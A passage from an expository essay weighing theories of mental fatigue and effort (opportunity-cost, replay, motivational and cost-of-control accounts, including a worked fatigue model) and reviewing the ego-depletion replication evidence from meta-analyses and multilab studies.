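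The accounts also differ about what would relieve a tired person. If fatigue only reflects the value of the best alternative, he could recover by switching to any more worthwhile task, however demanding. If it reflects the value of replay, he needs a rest, or at least an activity that leaves the relevant parts of his brain free. The replay account fits the fact that tired people often want to do nothing in particular, which is hard to explain if fatigue signals that something else is more worth doing.

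The woman's fatigue after arithmetic is harder to explain with the replay model. She has known the method since school, and because the numbers are different every time, going over old problems would hardly help with new ones. The model therefore implies that she should have little left to replay, yet after five hours she is tired. The participants whom Wiehler and colleagues studied for a day had also trained on their tasks the day before, but the hard versions still shifted their choices. Even if the hard tasks never became automatic, that would not resolve the problem, because replay is valuable in the model for improving future choices, and a task can keep needing control long after people have stopped getting better at it.

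The speed of replay also makes it hard for the model to explain why a person may be tired for a whole evening. At 25 times the speed of action, the brain could replay an hour's work in less than two and a half minutes. The model needs a further assumption, for example that the brain has to replay the same experiences many times, or that memory benefits from offline processing in other ways, which Agrawal and colleagues think likely.

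Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether fatigue signals the value of replay. They suggest disrupting offline processing, for instance with magnetic pulses to the brain, and then measuring how tired people feel and how much they want to rest. Just preventing people from taking breaks would not be enough, since resource theorists also expect people without breaks to be tired. People with damage to the hippocampus might provide another test. Agrawal and colleagues expect that such people still get tired, which would seem to count against the model. They reply that other brain regions may also support offline processing, or that the frontal regions that estimate the value of replay may be intact even when replay is not. Both replies are reasonable, but they would make the model harder to refute.

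### Boredom as the value of exploring

Kurzban and colleagues did not need to separate fatigue from boredom, since both could reflect the value of doing something else. Agrawal and colleagues do separate them, proposing that boredom signals the value of gathering new information, while fatigue signals the value of thinking over the information one already has.

They illustrate this with a choice between two options, which one can picture as slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts by paying 0, and its payout rises or falls by 1 with equal probability every turn. However long a person plays the steady machine, she can expect the other to pay 0 on average, but she becomes less certain of what it would actually pay. After two turns, there is a one in four chance that it pays 2. After 100 turns, it is almost as likely as not to pay more than the steady machine, and often a lot more.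 If she tries it and it pays well, she can stay, and if it doesn't, she can go back after one bad turn. Trying it therefore becomes more valuable the longer she plays the steady machine.

This explains why boredom grows with time, which was only assumed in the birthday example. It also explains why people can be bored by tasks that are too easy or far too hard, since they learn nothing from either. Andra Geana and colleagues had people predict numbers between 0 and 100. In one version they saw the answer first, in another the numbers were completely random, and in a third the numbers clustered around an average they could learn. When people could move freely between versions, they spent the most time on the one they could learn from, although they would have earned more from the one that showed the answers.

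Separating boredom from fatigue also helps to interpret the daylong experiments. In both the Wiehler study and an earlier version of it, only people who did the hard tasks became more inclined to take small, immediate rewards. Agrawal and colleagues argue that if boredom had caused this shift, it should have been larger among people doing the easy tasks. People's own reports separate boredom from fatigue less clearly. In a 2019 study by Marina Milyavskaya and others, a boring task raised ratings of fatigue more than an effortful one did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may have misled people, or that bored participants let their minds wander and this tired them. The second suggestion seems at odds with a theory in which fatigue is supposed to make room for offline thinking.

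### Fatigue as a change in what people want

Other psychologists had already explained fatigue in terms of motivation, but without assigning a value to the alternative activity. Robert Hockey treats fatigue as a kind of emotion that interrupts what a person is doing so that they can consider other goals. In his view, people tire most when they have to pursue goals they did not choose, which would explain why an evening of a difficult hobby can be less tiring than an hour of dull paperwork.

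Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed in 2012 that after exerting self-control, people care less about what they ought to do, care more about what they would enjoy, and become more alert to possible rewards. This challenges the assumption, in the case of Mark, the student choosing between revising and drinking, that holding his temper all afternoon did not change the value of drinking. If Inzlicht and Schmeichel are right, drinking is worth more to him afterwards, and revising is harder because he is giving up more to do it.

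Under their proposal, effort on one task can affect another without depleting any resource. The proposal does not by itself explain why restraint changes what people want. People may feel that they have earned a treat, or it may be useful to alternate between duty and pleasure. A resource theorist can also accept that wants change and attribute this to a declining resource.

### Why a harder memory task should feel worse

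People find the 3-back more effortful than the 2-back. Otto and colleagues point out that this is puzzling if effort reflects the value of the best alternative. For someone in a laboratory, that alternative may be daydreaming, which is worth the same whichever version of the task it would replace. The two versions should then be equally effortful.

The obvious reply is that people can daydream a little while they work. Suppose daydreaming with her full attention is worth 6 points a minute to the participant. If the 2-back leaves her half of her capacity for daydreaming, she gives up 3 points a minute. If the 3-back leaves her a tenth, she gives up 5.4. The harder task therefore has a higher opportunity cost, even though the value of daydreaming with full attention hasn't changed.

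Otto and colleagues think something like this may be true. Going from the 1-back to the 2-back adds steps, such as suppressing the wrong letters, which leave less room for anything else. However, they warn that the reply depends on a particular definition of opportunity cost, and that the concept may be too loosely constrained.

The reply can be tested. If it is right, effort should stop rising once a task takes up all of a person's capacity, because making the task harder cannot leave any less room for daydreaming. Effort should also hardly rise at all for someone who has nothing pleasant to daydream about.

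Rival explanations of the difference don't involve alternative activities. In one, effort depends on how much information a person has to process to get from her expectation to her response. Otto and colleagues illustrated this by training small artificial neural networks on the 1-back or the 2-back. Each new letter changed activity more in the 2-back network than in the 1-back network, because the 2-back network also had to represent a letter that would matter only on the next trial. On this theory, a harder task should feel worse even to a person with no alternatives.

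### The good book and the steep hill

Holton and Holton (2026) argue in *When do we experience effort?* that the idea of effort as a signal of cost is ambiguous. They imagine someone reading a difficult book for a book club instead of watching television. Reading is worth 10 to her and television 5, and at first the reading takes effort. Half an hour later the book has become gripping, so reading is worth 15 and no longer takes effort. Television is still worth 5, so she is giving up as much as before. To explain why the effort has gone, the cost theorist has to say that effort depends on how the value of the alternative compares with that of the present activity.

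Then they imagine someone cycling up a steep hill to a friend's party. The party is worth 10 and the climb costs 5. On the way, the cyclist learns that good friends will be there and that Beyoncé has turned up, which raises the value of the party to 1,000. If effort depended on comparing the party's value with the climb's cost, the climb should now feel effortless, but it still feels hard. In this case effort seems to depend on the cost alone.

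A defender of the opportunity-cost account could reply that Kurzban and colleagues set out to explain mental effort, not aching calves. The account would then no longer explain physical and mental effort in the same way, but it might still explain mental fatigue. This reply only partly succeeds, because the hill example can be adapted to mental work. If someone offered the woman a million euros for another hour of correct multiplication, she would certainly continue, and it would probably still feel like hard work.

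It may be better to say that effort depends on how much control a task takes up, as well as on what else that control could do. A gripping book holds the reader's attention, so she needs little control to keep reading and gives up less by doing so, even though television is as good as ever. Offering a million euros for multiplication does not reduce the control it requires. This reply covers both cases, but it departs from the version that Holton and Holton attribute to Kurzban and colleagues, in which effort reflects the balance of costs and benefits. Pay would still affect whether the woman continued, but would have less effect on how hard the work felt.

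Holton and Holton also object that people give up many things without feeling any effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks the teacher's anger and falls behind in class. The child may be well aware of this, but watching television is still not effortful. Again, a defender can answer that watching television takes little control. This answer works less well for another of their examples, a person having a furious row with a partner. The row occupies his whole mind, and he knows that it is pointless and that he could be using the time much better. Yet he continues without effort and would find it very effortful to stop.

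In their own view, people feel effort when they resist a signal that prompts them to do something, such as hunger, pain, anxiety or fatigue. The angry man isn't resisting any such signal while he shouts. They give the example of someone who spends two hours failing to fix a laptop and then slams it shut. He is still frustrated, but he no longer feels effort because he has stopped resisting the frustration. Similarly, the woman will still be tired when she puts the arithmetic aside, but she will no longer be exerting herself.

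This view treats fatigue as one of the things that people resist, and leaves open what produces it. The urge to stop could still reflect the value of an alternative, and effort would then be the experience of overriding that urge. The objections are therefore more damaging to the opportunity-cost account of effort than to the opportunity-cost account of fatigue. But if fatigue is a signal to switch, the distinction between effort and fatigue also makes it harder to explain why people still feel tired after switching to the best activity available.

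### Whether switching needs an unpleasant feeling

Wiehler and colleagues object that fatigue seems unnecessary on a purely functional account. If there is a good reason to switch tasks, the brain could work this out and do so "without generating an illusion of fatigue". People change activities all day without feeling bad first.

Kurzban and colleagues hold that the feeling of fatigue motivates people to reassign their mental processes. One can defend this by comparing fatigue with hunger. A brain could in principle work out that it was time to eat without producing a feeling, but hunger distracts people from what they are doing, and they can still put off eating if they have a good enough reason. The estimate of what a person gives up by staying on a task may be rough and may leave out things she knows, such as that she will fail her exam unless she works for another hour. Because she can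 resist fatigue, the estimate can influence her without determining what she does. If this is right, fatigue should be strongest when a person has both a reason to continue and an attractive alternative, and she may hardly notice it when nothing keeps her from switching.

That explains why a signal that people can override would be useful. It does not explain why the signal should be a conscious, unpleasant feeling, but neither do the rival theories. A fuel gauge can show that the tank is nearly empty without the car feeling anything, so a resource theorist who thinks that fatigue protects a dwindling stock also has to explain why the warning is unpleasant. The objection is stronger if one takes "illusion" seriously, because a person who says she is exhausted seems to be describing her own condition, whereas on the opportunity-cost account the feeling mostly signals the value of something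 else.

### Illnesses in which fatigue blocks the alternatives

The hardest cases for the account are illnesses such as burnout and depression. Wiehler and colleagues argue that fatigue in these conditions prevents people from enjoying the opportunities it supposedly directs them towards. Someone with severe burnout may be too tired to answer an email, but also too tired to see a film or have dinner with friends, so the fatigue does not seem to free them for anything better.

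A useful signal can still go wrong. Pain protects people from injury, for example, but chronic pain can continue long after an injury has healed. Under the opportunity-cost account, however, fatigue should become excessive when people overestimate the value of what else they could be doing. People with depression tend to expect little pleasure from anything. If every alternative looks worthless to them, they give up little by continuing and should feel less fatigue than other people.

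The replay model may resolve this difficulty, because the alternative it proposes is going over the past, not an enjoyable activity. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people with post-traumatic stress disorder relive events and ruminate because a traumatic event may be so much worse than they expected that a normally sound system for choosing what to replay keeps returning to it. The idea could be extended to fatigue. If the brain persistently overvalued going over the past, it would signal that almost any activity, including dinner with friends, was keeping the person from something more important. Agrawal and colleagues do not apply their model to burnout or depression, and the extension would hold only if people with these illnesses were tired in proportion to how much they ruminate. A lasting physical change that made control harder to exert would explain more simply why the email,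 the film and the dinner all seem too much.

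## The view that exertion raises the cost of control and motivation decides

The combined account begins with a physical change of this kind, which raises the cost of control, so a person carries on only if the task is worth it. In her fifth hour, the woman doing multiplication can still carry her digits correctly, but because of the higher cost she will cut corners or stop unless she has a good enough reason to be accurate.

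The account's best-known proponent is the French neuroscientist Mathias Pessiglione, who worked on the daylong experiments with Wiehler. He and three colleagues set it out in 2025, and he gave the CNRS seminar of the same title. The seminar abstract describes fatigue as an objective after-effect of exerting control, probably caused by a build-up of potentially toxic by-products. If the after-effect is objective, people can be fatigued without feeling it, which may be why Wiehler and colleagues trusted participants' choices over their ratings.

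The account does not depend on any particular substance. Pessiglione's candidate is glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. *Is your brain tired?*, a feature in *Nature*, describes a looser hypothesis that he shares with the neuroscientist Vikram Chib. In this hypothesis, either depleted energy stores or accumulated waste could cause mental fatigue, as long as the change affects how the brain weighs the costs and benefits of mental effort.

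Müller and Apps (2019), in *Motivational fatigue*, developed a similar framework from a review of brain research. Fatigue affects regions including parts of the frontal lobes and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Other researchers had already linked these regions to motivating effort, persisting towards goals and sensing one's internal state. Tired people may therefore do worse partly because they value the work less, even if they are still able to do it.

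### What it shares with its rivals

Like the resource account, the combined account explains how fatigue could carry over between unrelated tasks, such as from Mark's argument to his revision. It could also explain why hard mental work puts people off exercise, since continuing to cycle requires overriding the urge to stop.

On this view, nothing has to run out, so a large enough reward should get even a very tired person through a task that would be impossible under the resource account. The weakened-circuits model of André and colleagues lies between the two views because, like the resource account, it has a point at which performance has to fall.

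The combined account takes its weighing of costs and benefits from the same tradition as the opportunity-cost account of Kurzban and colleagues, but the two differ over what happens when the alternatives change. If the woman's sister calls off the party, the woman has less reason to stop multiplying, but on the combined account multiplying is still as costly as it was a minute earlier. She should also still be tired after switching to a better activity, if that activity needs control too.

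### Fatigue from one trial to the next

Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, expressed the idea in equations and tested them on physical effort, although the same form would suit mental work equally well. While in a brain scanner, 36 people each made 216 choices between resting for five seconds for 1 credit and squeezing a handgrip for 6, 8 or 10 credits. The squeeze required 30, 39 or 48% of their full strength.

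The value of accepting an offer to work is

value = R − (RF + UF) × k × E²

R is the reward and E the effort, both expressed as levels. Here 6, 8 and 10 credits are reward levels 4, 5 and 6, and the three squeezes are effort levels 2, 3 and 4. The number k measures how much this person minds effort when fresh. RF is *recoverable fatigue*, which short rests reduce, and UF is *unrecoverable fatigue*, which they do not. Both start at 0.5, so they add up to 1 and the cost is initially k × E².

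After a trial of work, both kinds of fatigue rise in proportion to the effort:

new RF = RF + α × E

new UF = UF + θ × E

After a rest, UF stays the same and RF falls:

new RF = RF − δ × T

T is the time spent resting, and RF cannot fall below its starting level. The numbers α, θ and δ, which differ from person to person, measure how quickly each kind of fatigue builds up and how quickly the recoverable kind fades.

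Suppose a participant has k = 0.15, α = 0.075, θ = 0.0125 and δ = 0.2, and each rest counts as one unit of time. The experimenter keeps offering her the hardest squeeze for 6 credits, so R and E are both 4. Resting is always worth 1.

| Trial | RF | UF | Cost of working | Value of working | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 1.60 | Work |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 3.24 | 0.76 | Rest |
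| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2.76 | 1.24 | Work |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.40 | Rest |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.12 | 0.88 | Rest |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.64 | 1.36 | Work |

One rest is enough after her first squeeze, but she needs two after her second. After six squeezes, UF is 0.80, and the offer is worth only 0.88 to her however long she rests between trials. "Unrecoverable" means only that short rests during the session don't help, though a night's sleep presumably would.

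She would still work on trial 4 for higher pay, since an offer of 10 credits would be worth 2.4. Fatigue also affects hard offers more than easy ones, because it multiplies the cost. Between trials 1 and 4, the cost rises by 1.2 for the hardest squeeze and by 0.3 for the easiest.

Real people do not always take the better option, so the model gives a probability:

chance of working = e^(β × value) ÷ (e^β + e^(β × value))

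The higher β is, the more consistently a person chooses whichever option is worth more. With β = 3, the participant would have an 86% chance of choosing to work on trial 1 and a 33% chance on trial 2.

### What people chose

Before the main task, participants made similar choices knowing that only a tenth of those choices would count, so they had little chance to get tired. They accepted the offers later used in the main task at least 95% of the time. In the main task, where every choice counted, they increasingly turned down some of these offers, especially the hard ones. They could still do the work, succeeding on over 96% of the squeezes they attempted.

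The full model fitted participants' choices better than versions with only one kind of fatigue or none, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In a separate experiment, 40 people squeezed or rested as instructed and then rated their tiredness. Their ratings rose with effort and fell after rest, but the reward had no detectable effect on them. This fits the idea that exertion itself makes people tired, and that reward matters only when they decide whether to go on.

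The greater reluctance to do hard squeezes is also some evidence against the idea that rest simply became more valuable. If it had, offers of hard and easy squeezes should have lost the same amount of appeal. A defender of the opportunity-cost account could again appeal to daydreaming, since a growing wish to daydream would also reduce the appeal of the hardest squeezes the most. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out that boredom or the passage of time caused the unrecoverable part.

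### The same model with mental arithmetic

Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, tested related models on both kinds of effort. They analysed 57 people who squeezed a handgrip and 40 who did mental arithmetic, after excluding 11 others for not following instructions. In the arithmetic task, participants added or subtracted six numbers shown one after another, then had 1.5 seconds to pick the right total from three options. Those who chose to rest added six zeros instead. After each of the 234 trials, participants rated their fatigue from 0 to 100 before learning whether they had earned the reward.

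The model with both kinds of fatigue again fitted best for the handgrip, though not by a wide margin. The researchers estimated a 57% probability that, of the five models compared, it was the one that fitted best for the most people in the population.

The arithmetic results support the combined account less directly. Participants got 18% of the answers wrong, and 35% at the hardest level, and their fatigue rose more after errors. The best-fitting model, with a probability of 88%, still included two kinds of fatigue to explain the ratings. But in that model the cost of effort rises after each error, in proportion to the reward just missed, and does not depend on fatigue. Participants may therefore have been learning that hard sums often earned no reward, which would be a good reason to avoid them even when rested.

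The other results are mixed. Higher fatigue ratings were associated with fewer choices to work, as the combined account predicts. The ratings also predicted a particular reluctance to do harder squeezes, but not harder sums. A running total of past effort did predict reluctance to do the harder sums, though the evidence was weaker (p = .04). The researchers also found no change over the session in how mentally demanding people thought the sums were, which is a problem for the account if a higher cost of control should make the same sum feel harder.

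The arithmetic study also found little direct sign of recovery. After a rest, fatigue ratings fell by an average of 1.65 points in the handgrip study but rose by 0.21 in the arithmetic study. Participants in the arithmetic study rested by adding zeros under time pressure, which may not be very restful, so the result does not show that short breaks are useless for mental fatigue. But the evidence that part of fatigue is recoverable is much clearer for gripping than for mental work.

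Matthews and colleagues report that the winning models fitted the fatigue ratings almost perfectly, with a median R² of 0.99. But any model in which fatigue gradually accumulates would probably have come close, because the ratings mostly climbed through the session and the cursor started each time from the participant's previous answer.

### From tired regions to choices

If exertion raises the cost of control, information about the state of the control regions has to reach whatever part of the brain decides whether effort is worthwhile. Steward and Chib looked for this connection in 28 people aged 21 to 29, who did tiring memory tasks in a scanner and chose between an easy test for $1 and a harder one for up to $8. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Feeling Mental Exhaustion?* (2025), when participants reported fatigue, activity more than doubled from its starting level in both the right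 insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain important for working memory and control.

The connection between the regions also strengthened as people tired. In Scientific American's *How mental exhaustion changes the choices you make*, Chib explains that the stronger the connection was, the less inclined a person was to take the harder test. He interprets this as the prefrontal region sending information about its exertion to the insula, which uses it to value effort. The scanner measures blood flow, though, so the direction of influence is inferred from a statistical model.

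In an earlier experiment on physical fatigue, *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) concluded that the insula again estimated the value of effort, but using information from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. The two results suggest that thinking and squeezing tire different parts of the brain, which both then influence choices through the insula.

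But researchers disagree about how fatigue affects activity in the prefrontal cortex. In the earlier of the daylong experiments, participants had trained until 95% of their answers were correct at the start of the day. Pessiglione (2024) reports that fatigue did not affect their performance but reduced activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and made their choices more impulsive. Müller and colleagues also found lower activity in part of this region when unrecoverable fatigue was higher according to their model, whereas Steward and Chib found that activity increased with fatigue. Fatigue might make the region more active during the memory task and less active when people weigh a choice, which would reconcile the findings. Unless the account predicts when activity should rise and when it should fall, however, either result can seem to support it.

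Disrupting the region is a stronger test of its role than measuring its activity. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used brain stimulation to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex before people chose whether to do a demanding memory task. Effort then deterred people more, as expected if control costs more when the region works less well. But their computational model indicated that the disruption also reduced the fatigue that built up with exertion. The region therefore seems to contribute to fatigue as well as to the ability to cope with effort, in which case disrupting it does not quite reproduce the effects of tiring it.

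### What would count against it

According to the combined account, exertion raises the cost of effort, so evidence that long mental work mainly made people care less about rewards would count against it. In *Mental fatigue correlates with depression of task-related network and augmented DMN activity*, Gergelyfi, Sanz-Arigita and colleagues looked for such a change by scanning 25 people on a tiring day and on a control day. Fatigue was associated with lower activity in the regions that the task used but not in the brain's reward circuit, as the combined account would predict.

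Hard work should also cause more fatigue than easy work of the same length, but *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue* describes an experiment in which it did not. Thirty-one people with brain injuries and 17 healthy people did four blocks of the 2-back and four of the 0-back, which only requires recognising a letter. They reported about as much fatigue from the 2-back as from the 0-back.

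Pessiglione could answer that ratings miss the objective after-effect and that the hard task would have affected people's choices, but would then have to explain what the ratings do measure. Massar and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, point out that the main motivational theories all predict that people who feel more tired will avoid effort more, but they cite a study that found no significant correlation between the two. The arithmetic experiment later found a connection from trial to trial, so the feeling is probably relevant, but it may also reflect boredom and mistakes.

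Changing the reward or the alternatives would further test this view. If no reward could get exhausted people to do a task they managed easily when fresh, resource depletion would be the better explanation. If hearing that the party was cancelled made the arithmetic itself feel easier, rather than just making the woman more willing to continue, that would favour the opportunity-cost account.

### Whether it explains or only accommodates

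A critic could say that the account succeeds by borrowing from each rival. Its defenders can explain worse performance in tired people by a higher cost of control, and unchanged performance by a reward large enough to outweigh that cost. If they can adjust costs and rewards freely enough, no pattern of performance could refute the account.

Its defenders can answer that a well-designed experiment does not give them that freedom. Müller and colleagues estimated how much each person minded effort before the person was tired, then kept that number fixed. Their model also had to predict that people would turn down offers they had previously accepted, then accept them again after a rest. They compared it with simpler models, which could have performed better but did not.

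This is a good defence of the idea that fatigue changes how people weigh costs and benefits, at least for physical effort, but it does not show that anything physical has changed. RF and UF are numbers that rise with work, and they could equally represent a chemical, a running tally that the brain keeps, or the growing value of replaying recent events. Müller and colleagues leave this open. The combined account therefore needs independent evidence of a physical change that builds up with exertion and predicts how far a person's choices will shift. Pessiglione names a substance in advance, which makes the account easier to refute than a model that infers the extra cost from the choices it is meant to explain.

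Even then, it would explain only why the cost rises. People will pay to avoid the 3-back even when they are fresh, and Otto and colleagues observe that cognitive neuroscience has no agreed explanation for the cost of mental effort. The opportunity-cost account at least offers an explanation that applies from the first minute. A supporter of the combined account could accept it for the starting cost and attribute only the increase to exertion. The two accounts would then agree on why mental effort has a cost and disagree only about fatigue.

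## Whether earlier effort makes later performance worse

Psychologists disagree about whether Mark would revise badly after an afternoon of holding his temper, though all three accounts can explain why he would. Most of the evidence comes from the two-task design. Since 2016, researchers have used it in four large projects, each run at a dozen or more sites, with more than 9,000 participants in all.

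Studies usually report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If the comparison group solves 20 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the group that did a hard task first solves 18, then d is 2/5, or 0.4. A positive d here means that the hard-task group did worse on the second task. With a d of 0.6, a randomly chosen person from the hard-task group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 66 times in 100. With a d of 0.1, this would happen about 53 times in 100, close to the 50 expected if there were no effect. The brackets after each d give the 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

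### How missing results inflate an average

Martin Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that his laboratory had trouble reproducing ego depletion. Many other laboratories had reported success, so he and his colleagues combined the published experiments in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), a meta-analysis of 198 tests from 83 studies. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, a later defence of the effect, puts the number of participants at 10,782. The average effect size was d = 0.62 [0.57, 0.67].

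An average of published results can be misleading if journals select which results to print. Suppose that a hard first task has no effect, and 1,000 laboratories test it with 20 people in each group. With groups this small, d has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, and about 25 laboratories will reach that in the expected direction by chance. If journals print only those 25 results, the published average will be above 0.7. With 200 people in each group, a d of 0.2 is enough for significance, so the published average would be only a little over 0.2.

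Selective publication can be detected because it makes the reported effects larger in smaller studies. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, found this pattern in Hagger's meta-analysis, which they had consulted after their own experiments failed to produce the effect. Of the 198 tests, 151 were statistically significant. Given the size of the studies, only about 125 should have been significant, even if every reported effect was accurate.

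To correct for this, they plotted each result against its imprecision, fitted a line, and extended it to a hypothetical study with perfect precision. The estimated effect for such a study was d = −0.10 [−0.23, 0.02], which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The reliability of the correction is debatable. It did well in one case where researchers knew the right answer. Antidepressant trials have to be registered with the US regulator, so the unpublished ones are on record. The published trials gave an average effect of 0.41, and the full set gave 0.31. Correcting the published trials by this family of methods gave 0.29. But the method has two versions, and the one that produced −0.10 is accurate when the true effect is zero and corrects too much when it is not. The other version gave 0.25 [0.18, 0.32] for ego depletion, but Carter and McCullough set it aside under a rule that allows its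 use only if the first version has detected an effect. An older technique, which fills in studies that seem to be missing, added 73 and lowered the average only to 0.48, though it tends to correct too little.

Small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as using more demanding procedures. Carter and McCullough checked for such reasons by analysing different kinds of second task separately, and small studies still found larger effects. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*, accepted that the effect might be much smaller than they had reported but thought it was too early to dismiss it.

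In 2015, Evan Carter and others did a new meta-analysis that included unpublished studies. The average effect was 0.43 [0.34, 0.52] before any correction. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that the only reliable effect was on standardised test scores, and that the average for every other kind of second task was indistinguishable from zero. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, which defends the effect, objects that Carter's group discarded most of the relevant published work and relied heavily on unpublished studies from a few investigators.

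Baumeister argues that the published successes were not luck, because luck would have produced about as many published experiments in which tired people did better, and he knows of almost none. This would be a strong argument if researchers and journals treated both kinds of result alike. But a researcher who expects depletion and finds the opposite may well conclude that the experiment went wrong and not publish it.

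### Short tasks in many laboratories

The obvious remedy is to fix the method and analysis in advance and publish the results whatever they are. Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised the first such project on ego depletion, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, and published it in 2016. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, participants watched words on a screen and pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter e, but the hard-task group had to hold back if the e was near another vowel. The task took less than about ten minutes. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the key for the odd one out, which is harder when the digit's value conflicts with its position, as in 112, where the 2 comes third.

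The average effect size across the laboratories was d = 0.04 [−0.07, 0.15]. Discover Magazine's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* reports that all but one of the laboratories had predicted at least a small effect, and that two found a significant effect and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Critics blamed the letter task. In the original pen-and-paper version, people spend several minutes crossing out every e and then have to break the habit. In a commentary that shares the project's title, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), the psychologist Junhua Dang pointed out that the computer version skipped the first stage. If people never formed the habit, they had little to override. The organisers said they had chosen the tasks on Baumeister's recommendation. Baumeister says they rejected every procedure he knew to work, and that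 he then passed along one a colleague had come across, which he knew nothing about.

The next project answered several of these complaints. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked experts on depletion to propose tasks and let the 36 participating laboratories judge which were likely to work. Vohs is Baumeister's long-standing co-author, so the project is hard to see as an attack on the theory. She and Schmeichel did not see the data until independent analysts had finished the planned tests.

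In 20 of the laboratories, participants crossed out every e on a page for seven minutes. They then spent eight minutes on a second page, where the hard-task group had to follow new rules about neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace three figures, two of them impossible, for up to 20 minutes. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and the hard-task group had to avoid the letters a and n. Everyone then answered questions that call for a reasoned guess, such as how many seeds are in a watermelon.

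The laboratories tested 3,531 people, and about 2,460 remained after exclusions. The overall effect was d = 0.06 [−0.02, 0.14]. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around d = 0.3.

Writing without the letters a and n felt much harder than writing freely (d = 3.09 for rated effort), while the difference in rated effort for the letter-crossing task was only d = 0.46. Yet the writing task had no detectable effect on the guesses (d = 0.01 [−0.10, 0.12]). After the letter-crossing task, people gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, out of some 17 minutes, but made about as many attempts. So a few minutes of very effortful work did no measurable harm, which is a problem for any theory that says exertion itself does the damage, unless the damage takes longer to build up.

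Following rules they had set in advance, Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants, far more than they expected. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant (d = 0.08). Baumeister, apparently referring to this project, complains that the journal's editor had them feature the failure and put the success in an online supplement. But the analysis that included everyone was not the planned one, and the published abstract does report its result.

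Participants who said the first task had tired them showed a larger effect, so the task might harm performance only when it actually tires people. But they rated their fatigue after the second task, and someone who had just given up on a puzzle might be more likely to say she was tired. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, considered the whole project inconclusive. That seems right about a small effect, but the interval rules out an effect near the 2010 estimate of 0.62, at least for these tasks.

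In a third project from the same year, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues repeated an experiment that had produced an effect size of 0.48 in a single laboratory. Participants first did a Stroop task, naming the ink colours of 256 words. The ink didn't match the word in three-quarters of the hard-task group's trials, while it always matched for the easy-task group. Both groups then did an antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other. To identify the letter, people have to resist looking at the flash.

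Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the hard-task group made slightly more errors (d = 0.10 [0.01, 0.19]) and responded slightly more slowly (d = 0.10 [0.00, 0.19]). Only one laboratory found a significant increase in errors in its own data. An 80% chance of detecting an effect this small would require 1,571 people in each group, whereas the whole radish experiment had 67.

The results of the three projects are compatible, because a true effect anywhere between 0.01 and 0.14 would fall within all of their intervals. All three results indicate that a few minutes of self-control has little or no effect on what people do next.

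### Thirty to forty minutes of hard work

Dang and colleagues suggested that the effect was so small because most experiments on ego depletion, including theirs and the 2016 project, used first tasks of under ten minutes. A task that short may exhaust some people, leave others unaffected, and even warm a few up, so the average effect comes out near zero. They noted that researchers had reported medium to large effects in experiments with a first task of an hour or more. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) described one of these in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*. They had people practise the second task until they knew it well, then measured their performance on it before and after an hour of the Stroop task.

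Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested the suggestion with 2,078 people in 14 samples from around the world, some in laboratories and some online. This time the antisaccade task came first and lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Then came a Go/No-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but must hold back when a particular one appears.

People who had done the demanding first task did worse, with a d of 0.31 to 0.35. A statistical comparison favoured an effect over no effect by more than 700 to 1. Results varied across the 14 samples no more than expected by chance (I² = 0, where I² is the share of the variation between samples that chance does not explain). With this total sample size, the margin of error on d should be about 0.09 either way, which puts the effect well above zero and above the top of the interval from 2021.

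The effect is still modest. Someone picked at random from the hard-task group would do worse than someone picked at random from the other group about 59 times in 100. But it is about three times the size of the 2021 effect, and it appeared consistently, unlike earlier effects.

The length of the first task probably made the difference. This is less certain than the effect itself, because the experiments being compared also used different tasks. An experiment that randomly assigned people to 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same task would settle the question.

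The two tasks are also rather similar, since both mainly require people to stop themselves from doing something. If doing one makes people worse at the other, the cause could equally be tiredness in whatever circuits the two tasks share. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a single mental resource than it would be if having an argument made people worse at studying a textbook.

### Vindication, or an old phenomenon under a new name

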